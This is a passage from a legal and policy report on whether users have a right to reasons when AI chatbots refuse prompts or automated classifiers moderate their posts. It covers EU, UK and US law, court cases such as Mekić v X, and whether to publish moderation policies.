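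None of this gives users a right to reasons when ChatGPT refuses a question. Article 17 applies to hosting services and Article 20 to online platforms, but the Act defines a search engine only as an "intermediary service", without specifying whether it transmits, caches or hosts. A user who relied on the designation would still have to show that ChatGPT stores prompts at users' request and that the refusal was a restriction listed in Article 17. To use Article 20, the user would also have to show that the relevant part of ChatGPT spreads users' information to the public.

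It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the user figures count only people who use search, and that the chat interface doesn't necessarily search the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision doesn't appear to separate the product's functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. They leave open whether the Commission will designate the chat function separately, though they see a case for treating it as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Treating it that way still wouldn't require OpenAI to tell users why ChatGPT wouldn't answer.

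The Commission designated Microsoft's Bing a very large online search engine in April 2023, shortly after Microsoft had built a chatbot into it. *From "Googling" to "Asking ChatGPT"* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025) quotes Bing's transparency report of February 2025, in which Microsoft argues that Bing's search and AI features generally don't perform "content moderation" as the Act defines it, because users don't provide the output and Bing doesn't host it. Microsoft still described its filters and classifiers in the report. So a company can accept the designation and still maintain that the Act's rules on moderation don't cover its guardrails.

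Microsoft's argument is stronger for answers than for prompts, because users provide the prompts and the Act's definition of content moderation includes detecting information from users that breaks the service's terms. For a guardrail that blocks prompts, the main dispute is whether the service hosts them.

### Whether a chatbot hosts its users' prompts

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service under the Digital Services Act. They classify it as a hybrid of a search engine and an online platform, and treat both as types of hosting service. They argue that hosting is the closest fit for search engines among the Act's three kinds of intermediary service, because search engines keep users' queries to improve and personalise results. They add that lawmakers considered and rejected a separate category for search engines.

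They argue separately that using ChatGPT is an implicit request to store one's prompts, because users expect to find their old conversations when they return and a chatbot can't follow a conversation if it forgets each message. To show that an implicit request is enough, they cite Recital 14, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles. It refers to a "direct request" when discussing the spread of information to the public, but the Act doesn't use such strong language about storage.

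This argument seems persuasive for a chatbot with a saved history, but less so for ChatGPT's temporary chats. A user who chooses that mode has asked for nearly the opposite of storage, and OpenAI keeps the text for 30 days for its own reasons. A guardrail that rejects a prompt before it enters the conversation raises a similar doubt, because the service may never store the prompt on the user's behalf.

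Lorente and Gardhouse accept that ChatGPT doesn't currently spread prompts to the public. Users can share a conversation by link, but there is no public gallery where strangers can find it. They reach a different conclusion about custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files. The builder deliberately stores this material, and if the builder makes the GPT public, any registered user can find it. They therefore consider the catalogue of custom GPTs an online platform.

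Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo think that generative AI fits the Act badly, as they write in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026). EU law treats intermediaries leniently because they don't exercise editorial control over other people's content. A hosting service, for instance, isn't liable for an illegal post until it learns of the post. A chatbot's user supplies only the prompt, and the system produces everything else. If that counts as creating content, the company providing the chatbot resembles a publisher more than a host.

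Even so, Bassini and Palumbo would apply the Act to generative AI, or create a special regime modelled on it. AI companies would have to manage the risks of their products and respond to reports of illegal content, and in return they would get the same protection from liability as hosts. Bassini and Palumbo also find it paradoxical that the Commission can act on a chatbot built into a large platform, such as Grok on X, but perhaps not on a standalone chatbot.

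The two positions are closer than they look. Lorente and Gardhouse agree with Bassini and Palumbo that the model's answers don't meet the definition of hosting, so a withheld answer doesn't count as information that the user provided under either view. Bassini and Palumbo mention Lorente and Gardhouse's concession about prompts but don't discuss custom GPTs, where the case for calling ChatGPT a platform is strongest. Bassini and Palumbo want to extend the Act because of harmful output, not refusals. Someone who wants an explanation for a refusal would benefit from their proposal only if the extended regime included Articles 17 and 20.

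Çetin and colleagues, writing for the research organisation AI Forensics, distinguish two ways companies control what a chatbot says. "Moderating behaviour" mostly happens before release, through the choice of training data, fine-tuning and human feedback. "Moderating content" happens while the product is running, through classifiers, filters and blocklists. They found signs of a runtime filter in Microsoft's Copilot before the 2024 European Parliament elections. Copilot refused 90% of election-related prompts in English but only 28% in German, and the web page's code labelled the refusals "meta-disclaimer" instead of formatting them like ordinary answers. This suggested that a separate layer had intervened before the model could reply.

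They associate moderating behaviour with the EU's AI Act, which treats AI systems as products that must be safe before they go on sale, and moderating content with the Digital Services Act. This is partly a proposal for how the two laws should work together, and their report first appeared before ChatGPT's designation, but the distinction also helps in reading the current law. A developer trains a model to avoid a subject before any particular user has typed anything, so the resulting refusal is hard to describe as action against that user's information. A guardrail checks one person's prompt, which is much closer to what a moderator does with a post. If Article 17 covers any refusals, the case is stronger for those that come from a guardrail.

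### How OpenAI and Anthropic describe their own scope

Both companies publish reports under the Act, but they differ on what it covers. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers five services: ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, the catalogue of custom GPTs, the OpenAI Developer Forum and Sora 1, a video generator. It lists ChatGPT as a whole, separately from its search feature. According to the letter, users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" through a complaint system in accordance with Article 20.

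Only online platforms have to offer that system, so OpenAI seems to accept that at least part of what it runs is a platform. The custom GPTs and the developer forum are the obvious candidates. The letter doesn't specify which decisions users can challenge, and a company may report on services or offer appeals beyond what the law requires, so a ChatGPT user can't conclude from the letter that they can challenge a refusal.

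One detail in it could help such a user, though. The Commission's reporting template has a category for suspending the provision of a service, and OpenAI reports its warnings to users under it. If a warning can count as a suspension for reporting purposes, it seems less strange to argue that a blocked prompt is a partial suspension under Article 17. But OpenAI may have found no better category, and its choice doesn't bind a court.

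Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) takes a narrower view of its chatbot service, Claude.ai. According to its overview, only "some aspects" of the service fall within the Act, but the overview doesn't list them. Anthropic says Claude's built-in protections, including the model's constitution, human feedback and prompt classifiers, apply to aspects outside the Act. It mentions these protections only because they make the service safer overall.

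The overview then describes classifiers that enforce Anthropic's usage policy while people use Claude. Some are Claude models that follow a prompt, so they resemble the policy-following classifiers in this report. Anthropic doesn't say whether it considers their verdicts moderation under the Act. For the services it treats as covered by the Act, it names two kinds of enforcement, blocking web addresses in search results and taking action against accounts. It also says that the Commission's templates don't always suit a service like Claude.ai.

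The companies' products are similar enough that the different boundaries probably reflect legal judgement more than technology. Neither document includes a commitment to give a statement of reasons for an individual refusal. Anthropic lets banned users appeal, regardless of what the Act requires. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received about 398,000 appeals and overturned about 42,000 bans. Article 17 also lists account closure, so a banned user has a much easier argument than a user whose prompt was refused, provided that the service hosts something for the banned user and banned them over what they supplied.

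### Four services put to the test

None of the four services below lets people search the whole web, so the table leaves out the question about search engines.

| Decision | Stored at the user's request? | Spread to the public? | Whose text? | Result under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game forum removes a post | Yes | Yes | The member's | Article 17 applies, and so do Articles 20 and 21 unless the forum is a small firm |
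| The forum's AI helper refuses a question | Arguably, if it keeps a chat history | No | The member's if the guardrail blocked the question, the model's if it blocked the answer | Article 17 is doubtful for the question and doesn't cover the answer |
| OpenAI removes a custom GPT from its store | Yes | Yes | The builder's | Articles 17, 20 and 21 apply |
| A shop's customer-service bot refuses a request | Probably not | No | The customer's or the model's | Probably outside the Act |

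The Act was written for services like the forum's public threads, and the main uncertainty is whether it covers posts that the classifier blocks before they appear. The forum might argue that it never hosted such a post and so never restricted it. But Article 17 covers "any restrictions of the visibility" of what a user provides, regardless of how the provider imposes them. A forum that blocked posts this way without giving users reasons would run a considerable risk of breaching the Act.

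The AI helper's position depends on choices that the forum may have made without thinking about the law. Lorente and Gardhouse's argument about implicit requests applies to the helper if members can reopen old conversations, but it is much weaker if the software discards each question after answering it. If the forum also let members ask the helper questions in a public thread, each question would be a post like any other, and the forum would have to give reasons for removing it.

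Repeated verdicts can also change the outcome. Suppose the forum counts each CH2 verdict against the member and locks them out of the helper for a month after the third. This suspends part of the forum's service because of what the member typed, which fits the wording of Article 17 far better than a single refusal does. If the forum is too big for the small-firm exemption, the member could probably also complain under Article 20, which covers partial suspensions by online platforms. The forum would then have to justify all three verdicts, although it may have owed the member no explanation for any of them at the time.

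With the custom GPT, the protections go to the builder, who wrote the instructions and uploaded the files. People who used the GPT lose access to it, but OpenAI hasn't restricted anything of theirs, so they aren't entitled to a statement of reasons. If the builder had kept the GPT private, OpenAI would still be storing it at the builder's request but not sharing it with the public, so Article 17 would still apply but Article 20 would be harder to invoke.

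The shop may well keep a transcript of each chat, but for its own records, not because customers asked it to store anything. If the shop also publishes customer reviews, which are information that users provide to the public, it would have to consider whether they are a minor, ancillary feature or a platform, but that wouldn't change the bot's status. If the bot refuses to answer a customer's question about a faulty product, the customer would have to look to other laws for a right to an explanation.

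## Data protection law and the rules in Britain and the United States

The shop's customer could start with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which applies whether or not a service hosts what people write. A question typed from a logged-in account is personal data. The forum's note that the question broke CH2 is too, because EU courts treat opinions and assessments about an identifiable person as such. But the GDPR's strongest rights cover only decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone.

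### The right to an explanation

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still take such decisions if a contract with the person makes them necessary, if the law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision and its likely consequences.

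In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, the decision is solely automated, and its effects are legal or similarly significant. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that its clients made the actual decisions. The court held that the score was itself a decision, because a poor score almost always led banks to refuse the loan. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which companies must respect even if nobody complains.

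If a forum's moderator approves nearly every flag from the classifier without reading the post, the forum will struggle to argue that a person made the decision.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. The case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this standard, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

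On the game forum, a similar explanation might be that the classifier treats questions about what triggers anti-cheat software as requests for help with evasion, but would have allowed a question about how to challenge a mistaken ban. The member would learn which part of the harm policy decided the case, but wouldn't see the whole file. The forum couldn't just quote its public sentence about cheating if the classifier had applied a stricter rule.

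Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company making this argument must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a rule.

### *Mekić v X*

A Dutch court has applied the same articles in a case about a social media account. On 11 October 2023 Danny Mekić posted criticism of EU plans to scan private chats for child abuse material. The post contained the Dutch word for child pornography, and the detection software used by X, formerly Twitter, flagged it. X then hid his account and posts from search results without telling him. He found out from other users who couldn't find him. X lifted the restriction five days later, after a review showed that it was unjustified, again without telling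 him.

Mekić asked X for his data and an explanation. A month later X referred him to its privacy policy, and it did not tell him which post had caused the restriction until January 2024. By then he had taken the case to the district court, the Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), which ruled largely in his favour on 4 July 2024.

X argued that the decision wasn't automated because people had set the software's parameters. The court disagreed because no person had taken part in the decision to restrict this account. Human intervention would begin only when someone with the power to change the decision reviewed it using all the relevant information.

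The court also found that the decision could affect Mekić significantly. He used the account professionally, and the restriction made him harder to find. If X had reported him to NCMEC, an American organisation that works against child abuse, he might also have had trouble entering the United States. X denied making a report, and the court found too little evidence of one, but it still took the possible consequences into account.

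X should therefore have told Mekić about the restriction, the next steps and the possible consequences when it restricted his account, so that he could object. When he asked, it should have explained the factors behind the decision in enough detail for him to contest it. The court accepted that X could restrict an account while it investigated a post. It also said that Mekić's access request didn't entitle him to the algorithm, which he hadn't asked for, but that X couldn't avoid its duties by citing trade secrets in general terms. X had a month to comply, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay. In a separate ruling that week, the same court found that X had also broken the Digital Services Act by hiding the account without telling him, according to Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*.

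The order also covered Guano, X's chronological record of the actions it takes on an account. X released its Guano notes on Mekić but blacked out large parts, and the dispute went to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the judges read the unredacted notes and rejected most of X's reasons for the redactions. X couldn't explain, for instance, how showing Mekić the content labels on his own account would help anyone get around its systems. The court let X withhold employees' names. It also let X withhold the exact times of automated actions, because response times might help people who run bots.

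Claudia van Bruggen, the Dutch state secretary for justice, told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* (2026) that the appeal ruling of 14 April 2026 applied Article 15 without reinterpreting it. She added that companies can successfully refuse access only in exceptional circumstances.

The right to a copy of one's own data doesn't depend on the Article 22 threshold, so the dispute over the notes is also useful to people with much smaller grievances. After a single refusal, the member of the game forum could ask for the log entry on their question, including the verdict, rule number and rationale. The forum would normally have a month to reply. The district court also required X to provide enough of the surrounding document to put the data in context. The member could cite that ruling when asking for the text of CH2, though the policy itself isn't information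 about them. If the forum's classifier returns only a 1 or a 0, the member may learn little from the log entry.

### Whether a block or a ban is significant enough

The Amsterdam court used guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities to decide what counts as significant. Under those guidelines, a decision is significant if it could considerably affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting effect, or lead to exclusion or discrimination.

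One blocked prompt probably doesn't have a legal or similarly significant effect, since the user can reword the question or ask elsewhere. In June 2024, the Ghent Court of Appeal ruled in a Belgian politician's case against Meta that even the stronger measures of deleting his posts and putting warnings on his page had no such effect. The court found that reducing the page's reach did, because it limited his ability to spread political messages (Stolle, 2024, *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META*).

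A single block can still have serious consequences outside the service. If the forum automatically reported the member to the game's publisher as a cheat developer, and the publisher closed the member's account and withdrew their purchases, the member would have a much better argument.

With a pattern of blocks, the total effect matters more than the number. Ten refusals in an evening may only be annoying, but a member who earns a living from guides to the game could argue that repeated refusals from the helper affect their work. Mekić's restriction lasted only five days, so even a short restriction can count if the person depends on the account. The forum could reply that it made many small decisions, none of them significant. That reply wouldn't work if three verdicts led to a month's lockout, because the lockout is a single decision with its own effect.

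A ban is the moderation decision most likely to qualify under Article 22, especially if the user paid for the service, earns money through it, or loses contacts and files. A ban from a hobby forum with many alternatives might not qualify. The decision must also be automated, so Article 22 wouldn't apply if a moderator examined the evidence and was free to decide otherwise.

If a ban does qualify, the forum would probably argue that it needs automated decisions to carry out its contract with members. It would still have to give members a way to contest those decisions. The Ghent court ruled against Meta partly because the politician couldn't challenge the restriction on his reach. It also found Meta's privacy policy inadequate because the policy mentioned "automated processing" without properly telling users about automated decisions. For that reason, it held that even the deletions were unlawful,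 although they fell below the threshold. A forum should therefore disclose its automated moderation even if it expects few bans.

### The digital omnibus and the AI Act

The EU is considering changes to the GDPR as part of its "digital omnibus", a package to simplify its digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the Commission's proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into something weaker. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise text did not include that change.

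The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but this didn't change the law. Negotiations with the European Parliament begin only once Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The EU had already adopted the package's AI rules on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

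One of the Council's proposals could affect users who ask for their moderation records. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that a company could treat a request as excessive if it can show "an abusive intention", for example when someone sends many similar requests solely to cause harm. X had suggested that Mekić, as a journalist and researcher, might want to write about its systems, but the Amsterdam court held that another motive wouldn't in itself make his request an abuse. Under either test, a forum would have little basis for calling a single request from a curious member abusive.

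Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on certain high-risk systems, such as those used to hire people or assess credit, but content moderation isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 covers search services and "user-to-user" services, where one person can encounter what another has posted. The game forum is a user-to-user service, so the Act applies to it if it targets the United Kingdom or has a significant number of users there. The basic duties on terms and complaints apply to small firms too.

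The forum's terms must explain how it protects people from illegal content. If it uses "proactive technology" for this, such as a classifier that scans posts before anyone reports them, the terms must describe the kind of technology, when the forum uses it and how it works. A general description would probably be enough, and the Act doesn't require the forum to publish the classifier's instructions. A classifier that looks only for lawful posts about cheating wouldn't fall under this duty.

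The forum must also have a complaints procedure that is easy to use, including for children. Members can complain if the forum removes their post as illegal, or warns, suspends or bans them for posting it. They can also complain if proactive technology removes a post or makes it less visible in a way that the terms don't provide for. If the terms mention a classifier that looks for threats, but it removes a thread about anti-cheat software, the member who started the thread has grounds for a complaint. They probably wouldn't if the terms mentioned a classifier that checks for breaches of any forum rule, which gives services a reason to describe their classifiers broadly.

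The Act places no general duty on services to tell people that their posts have been removed, so some people who could complain won't know they have a reason to. Ofcom, the regulator, enforces the Act but doesn't settle individual disputes.

The largest services, known as Category 1, have further duties once Ofcom puts them on its register. A service qualifies if it recommends content to users and has more than 34 million monthly users in the United Kingdom, or more than 7 million if users can also reshare posts. A Category 1 service must have systems designed to ensure that it removes posts and bans users only as its terms allow, with exceptions such as illegal content. This constrains hidden harm policies, because a service whose policy is stricter than its published terms risks breaching the duty whenever it enforces the extra restrictions. But the service could avoid the problem by writing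 vaguer terms.

A private conversation with a chatbot is mostly outside these rules, because no other user can encounter it. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the Act can apply if people share a chatbot's output with other users of the service, publish chatbots they have made, or use a chatbot to search several websites. Even on a search service, the people who run the affected websites can complain about removed or demoted results, but someone whose search the chatbot refuses has no equivalent right.

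In February 2026 the government announced that it would amend the Crime and Policing Bill to bring all chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content, with the aim of stopping chatbots from producing illegal material. The duties would give providers reason to block more, but the announcement didn't include a right for users to challenge a chatbot's refusal to answer a lawful question.

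British data protection law also changed in February 2026, when new rules replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Companies can now take significant automated decisions on more grounds, though limits remain for sensitive data, such as information on health or political opinions. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The rules still cover only decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, so they are more likely to help a user whom a service bans than one whose question it blocks.

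### The Texas and Florida laws

Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that require large platforms to explain individual moderation decisions. Supporters of both laws accused the platforms of suppressing conservative views.

| | Texas (House Bill 20) | Florida (Senate Bill 7072) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of service | More than 50 million monthly users in the United States | More than $100 million in annual revenue, or at least 100 million monthly users worldwide |
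| Rules | Publish an acceptable use policy | Publish detailed moderation standards and change them no more than once every 30 days |
| Notice | Tell the user about a removal and explain the reason | Give written notice within seven days, with a thorough rationale and an explanation of any algorithm that flagged the post |
| Appeal | Decide within 14 days, excluding weekends | No appeal required |
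| Enforcement of notice | State attorney general | State authorities, and users, who can claim up to $100,000 |

Florida's law comes closer to requiring disclosure of a harm policy. Without describing the policy, a platform would struggle to explain thoroughly how a policy-following classifier flagged a post. The 30-day limit on changes would also be awkward for a deployer that revises its policy within hours of discovering a new kind of abuse, at least if the policy counts as part of the published standards.

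The game forum is too small for either law to apply. On a larger service, the duties to give notice concern content that people post, so they are a poor fit for private prompts and the model's answers.

Both laws also restrict what platforms can remove. Texas prohibits moderation based on viewpoint, and Florida gives special protection to political candidates and news organisations. Much of the litigation concerns these restrictions, but the companies also object to the duty to explain.

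### The free-speech objection

NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, challenged both laws. They argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a platform's choice of what to publish, much as it protects a newspaper's, and that having to justify every removal burdens that choice. They point out that YouTube removed more than a billion comments in one three-month period. A platform facing damages of up to $100,000 for a failure to give proper notice might leave up posts it would rather remove.

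Texas and Florida reply that their laws require platforms to disclose facts about a service, as consumer protection laws often do. They rely on *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision that lets states require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services unless the requirement is unjustified or unduly burdensome. They also compare platforms to telephone companies, which have to carry everyone's calls, and argue that many platforms already send notices and hear appeals.

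In 2022, two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether states can require platforms to explain individual moderation decisions. The Eleventh Circuit found that Florida's requirement was probably unconstitutional because of the burden and potential damages platforms faced, but it would have allowed most of the general disclosure rules, including the duty to publish standards. The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas law, including its rules on notices and appeals, partly because the platforms already did much of what it required.

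In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided on 1 July 2024, the Supreme Court set aside both judgments. The justices agreed that the lower courts hadn't properly considered the full range of services and functions that the laws might cover. The majority wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and orders posts for a feed like Facebook's. It left the lower courts to decide whether requiring individual explanations unduly burdens expression. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed only with the outcome, noted that platforms already face similar requirements under the Digital Services Act and that these didn't appear to have unduly burdened their speech in Europe.

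The appeals courts sent the cases back to the trial courts to examine what the laws cover and how they affect each kind of service. *Moody* therefore left open whether users have a right to an explanation.

A California case suggests that the constitutionality of a disclosure rule depends on what companies must disclose. The state required large social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. X sued, and in September 2024 the Ninth Circuit found the reporting rules probably unconstitutional because they made companies express views on controversial subjects. California agreed in early 2025 not to enforce them. Telling a user that their post broke rule CH2 is closer to a statement of fact than reporting what counts as extremism is.

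Policy-following classifiers also weaken the companies' argument about cost. If a classifier returns a rule number and a rationale, the platform can put them in a notice automatically, even when it removes millions of posts. But the rationale may be wrong, and a company that could owe $100,000 for a poor explanation has reason to worry about sending it. A duty to name the rule and offer an appeal would probably be easier to defend in court than Florida's duty to explain the algorithm thoroughly.

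## Publishing the policy

The game forum could publish its harm policy in minutes, since it already has the file. But its staff wrote the file for a model, and parts of it might help people share cheats without getting caught.

### What the Principles and Article 14 ask for

The Santa Clara Principles state that every company should publish clear and precise rules where users can easily find them. The rules should show what the company prohibits, with "detailed guidance and examples of permissible and impermissible content". The company should do the same for content that it ranks lower instead of removing, and explain when it suspends accounts. The Principles call for less disclosure about automation. Users should know when automated tools made or assisted a decision, and should understand the logic of those tools at a high level.

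The largest companies should also publish the "key criteria" that their automated processes use. With a policy-following classifier, the key criteria for a rule like CH2 seem to be the text of the rule itself.

The 2018 version of the Principles also included a request that companies publish the guidelines their reviewers use. The 2021 version omits this request, although InternetLab had asked during the consultation for platforms to disclose moderators' internal guidelines. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Santa Clara Principles Open Consultation Report* (2021), respondents also complained that published policies often use vague terms such as "offensive". A harm policy serves the same purpose as a reviewer's guidelines, so the 2018 wording would have covered it more clearly than the current wording.

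Article 14 of the Digital Services Act makes some of this compulsory. A service's terms must cover its restrictions and the policies, procedures, measures and tools it uses for moderation, including algorithmic decision-making and human review. The terms must be written in plain, unambiguous language and be available in a machine-readable format. If most of a service's users are minors, as could well be the case for a game forum, the provider must explain the restrictions in a way that minors can understand.

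Providers must also tell users about significant changes to the terms. Inside Privacy's *Digital Services Act's Impact on Terms of Service* describes this duty as lighter than its equivalent in EU consumer law.

### Whether a general rule is enough

The forum's one-sentence public rule falls short of the Principles, because it contains no guidance and no examples.

The answer under Article 14 is less clear. The article requires "information on" moderation policies, which a good description could provide, and does not mention the instructions given to a classifier. Much depends on whether the harm policy explains the public rule or adds to it. If the harm policy counts a settings file as a cheat, the forum can argue that it is only explaining what "cheating" means. If it also told the classifier to block praise for rival games, no member could find that restriction in the public rule. The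 forum would then also have a problem under Article 17 when it removed a post, because its statement of reasons must name the contractual ground and explain why the post breaks it.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, measured how much a policy's detail matters. They first gave several models 242 words of definitions for the social network Bluesky's moderation labels. They then added longer texts, including about 1,200 words on what each label covers and leaves out. The added detail roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and brought their verdicts closer to those of human annotators.

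Between 95% and 96% of verdicts stayed the same whichever text the models were given. This is compatible with the fall in flags because harmful posts are rare. The annotators judged only 2.7% of a random sample unsafe, so changing a few verdicts per hundred can remove a large share of the flags. A short rule and a detailed one therefore produce the same verdict for most posts, but the detail often determines the verdict for someone whose post is borderline.

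In this experiment, the detail mostly favoured the user because it included the exceptions. A user who reads only a short definition may think a service forbids more than it does, and hold back posts that the classifier would have allowed.

### The case for publication

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a system of rules fails as law if the people subject to it can't find out what the rules are. People can follow a secret rule only by luck. Fuller thought publication was worth the trouble even if only one person in a hundred looked up the rules of their trade, partly because others would copy that person. On the forum, a few regular members would probably read CH1 and CH2 and answer everyone else's questions about them.

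Fuller was writing about states, which can imprison people, whereas a forum can only remove their posts or accounts. His argument still applies to the part of moderation that is supposed to guide behaviour. If members can't read the policy, they have to guess what it allows, and their guesses differ. One participant in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said that community rules are usually vague, "so different users have different interpretations".

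Fuller also thought that publication lets people criticise a rule and notice when officials ignore it. A member who had been through a mistaken ban could tell the forum that its definition of a cheat needs an exception for questions about false alarms, a flaw the forum's staff might take months to find. *Content Moderation Futures* makes the general point that low transparency limits the feedback experts and the public can give platforms. Majumdar and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. Bluesky doesn't disclose the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers had to use the rules of Hive, whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels automatically.

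### Evasion

Companies often keep detailed rules private because people who know exactly what is prohibited can adjust their behaviour just enough to evade the rules. This concern is especially strong for a policy-following classifier, because publishing its policy would reveal the exact text it applies.

Some edits that look like evasion are compliance. A member who reads CH2 and removes the download link from a post has done what the rule asks. If the edited post still does harm, CH2 has a gap that the forum would want to know about. The forum can also publish a rule without publishing how it finds violations. Members need CH1 and CH2 to know what they may post, but they don't need the list of words that sends a post to the classifier.

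A large experiment on Reddit offers some evidence on what happens when people see rules in detail. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) studied 97,616 people who had started writing a post in one of 33 communities. For a random half, software checked the draft against rules set by the community's moderators, and showed a message or blocked submission if the draft broke one. A typical rule was that titles must end with a question mark. The other half wrote and submitted posts as usual.

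The people who saw the rules submitted 13% fewer posts, but the number of posts that stayed up rose by 5.8%. Reddit's automatic moderation tool removed 35% fewer of their posts and comments, and other users reported their posts 9% less often.

The number of removals by human moderators hardly changed. The researchers suspected that two effects had cancelled out, with some people abandoning posts that broke the rules and others altering theirs just enough to pass the automatic check. Among people who had submitted something, moderators removed 17.7% more from the group that had seen the rules. This fits the researchers' suspicion but doesn't prove it. The comparison left out the people who gave up, so the two groups were no longer alike, and someone who fixed the fault flagged by the software may have broken another rule by mistake. Still, some evasion probably took place, alongside a larger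 gain in posts that followed the rules.

Many of the rules in the experiment were about format, such as requiring a question mark in the title, and few people profit from breaking them. Someone who sells cheats has much more reason to study CH2. But such people also adapt to rules they can't read. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) examined messages from 94 users whose chat the game platform had filtered, and found that they kept adjusting to the filter. In *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), which is about AI-generated posts on Reddit, a moderator thought that explicit rules might stop some ordinary users but noted that bots don't read them.

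Evasion is difficult to measure from a platform's own records. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) analysed 412 million Facebook comments. They found that after the automated system deleted a user's comment, that user had fewer comments hidden or deleted. They conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules, but a user who had learned to get past the system would also have fewer comments removed.

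There is also a theoretical argument that secrecy can make a classifier less accurate. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, model a firm that sorts people with a classifier, *f*. People can change how they appear to the classifier, at a cost, and they do so when a better result is worth it. If the firm keeps *f* secret, people respond to their own estimate of it, *f̂*. The "price of opacity" is the difference between the firm's error rates in the two situations:

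price of opacity = err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*)

The first term is the error rate when people respond to their estimate of the classifier, and the second is the error rate when they respond to the real one. If the difference is positive, the firm makes more mistakes by keeping the classifier secret.

For example, suppose a bank wants to approve everyone whose true score is above 10, and applicants can raise their apparent score by up to 2 points, so the bank sets the pass mark at 12. If applicants know the mark, everyone with a true score above 10 can reach it, and nobody else can. If the mark is secret and applicants believe it is 11.5, those between 10 and 11.5 raise their scores only to 11.5, and those between 11.5 and 12 do nothing because they think they have already passed. The bank then rejects every qualified applicant with a true score between 10 and 12, even though their guess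 was only half a point too low.

Something similar could happen to an innocent member who tries to word a question so that the classifier doesn't flag it. It would help to know that CH1 allows questions about anti-cheat software and that CH2 is about supplying cheats. But Ghalme and colleagues also show that the price of opacity can be negative, which means that secrecy makes the classifier more accurate. The firm in their model designs its classifier expecting people to adapt to it, which a deployer who writes a policy in an afternoon has not done. Firms can also choose something between full disclosure and secrecy. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), the firm can reveal a set of classifiers that includes the one it uses.

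None of these studies compared a service before and after it published a classifier's policy, so the effect of publication is unknown. The evidence suggests that publication is fairly safe where most people who break a rule are careless or mistaken, as on a hobby forum. It is riskier where an organised group makes money by getting prohibited content past the classifier.

### Secrets, harmful examples, cost and the freedom to leave

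Large companies already publish long content policies, though a deployer may regard its own as a trade secret because its staff spent months on definitions that a competitor could copy quickly. Majumdar and colleagues counted about 26,000 words in Meta's content policy and 9,400 in X's, and OpenAI gives away complete harm policies for others to use. A deployer can publish its policy without its test data and thresholds, which are probably harder to reproduce than its definitions. Courts have also been unwilling to accept general claims of secrecy when users ask about decisions on their own accounts.

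Some policies are also hard to publish in full because they contain harmful material. A policy on hate speech may quote slurs in its examples, and one on self-harm may describe methods. Publishing these examples would spread material the policy is meant to limit. The deployer can replace each harmful example with a description of its type. It can usually keep the examples of allowed content, which tend to be the most useful to someone who wants to follow the rules.

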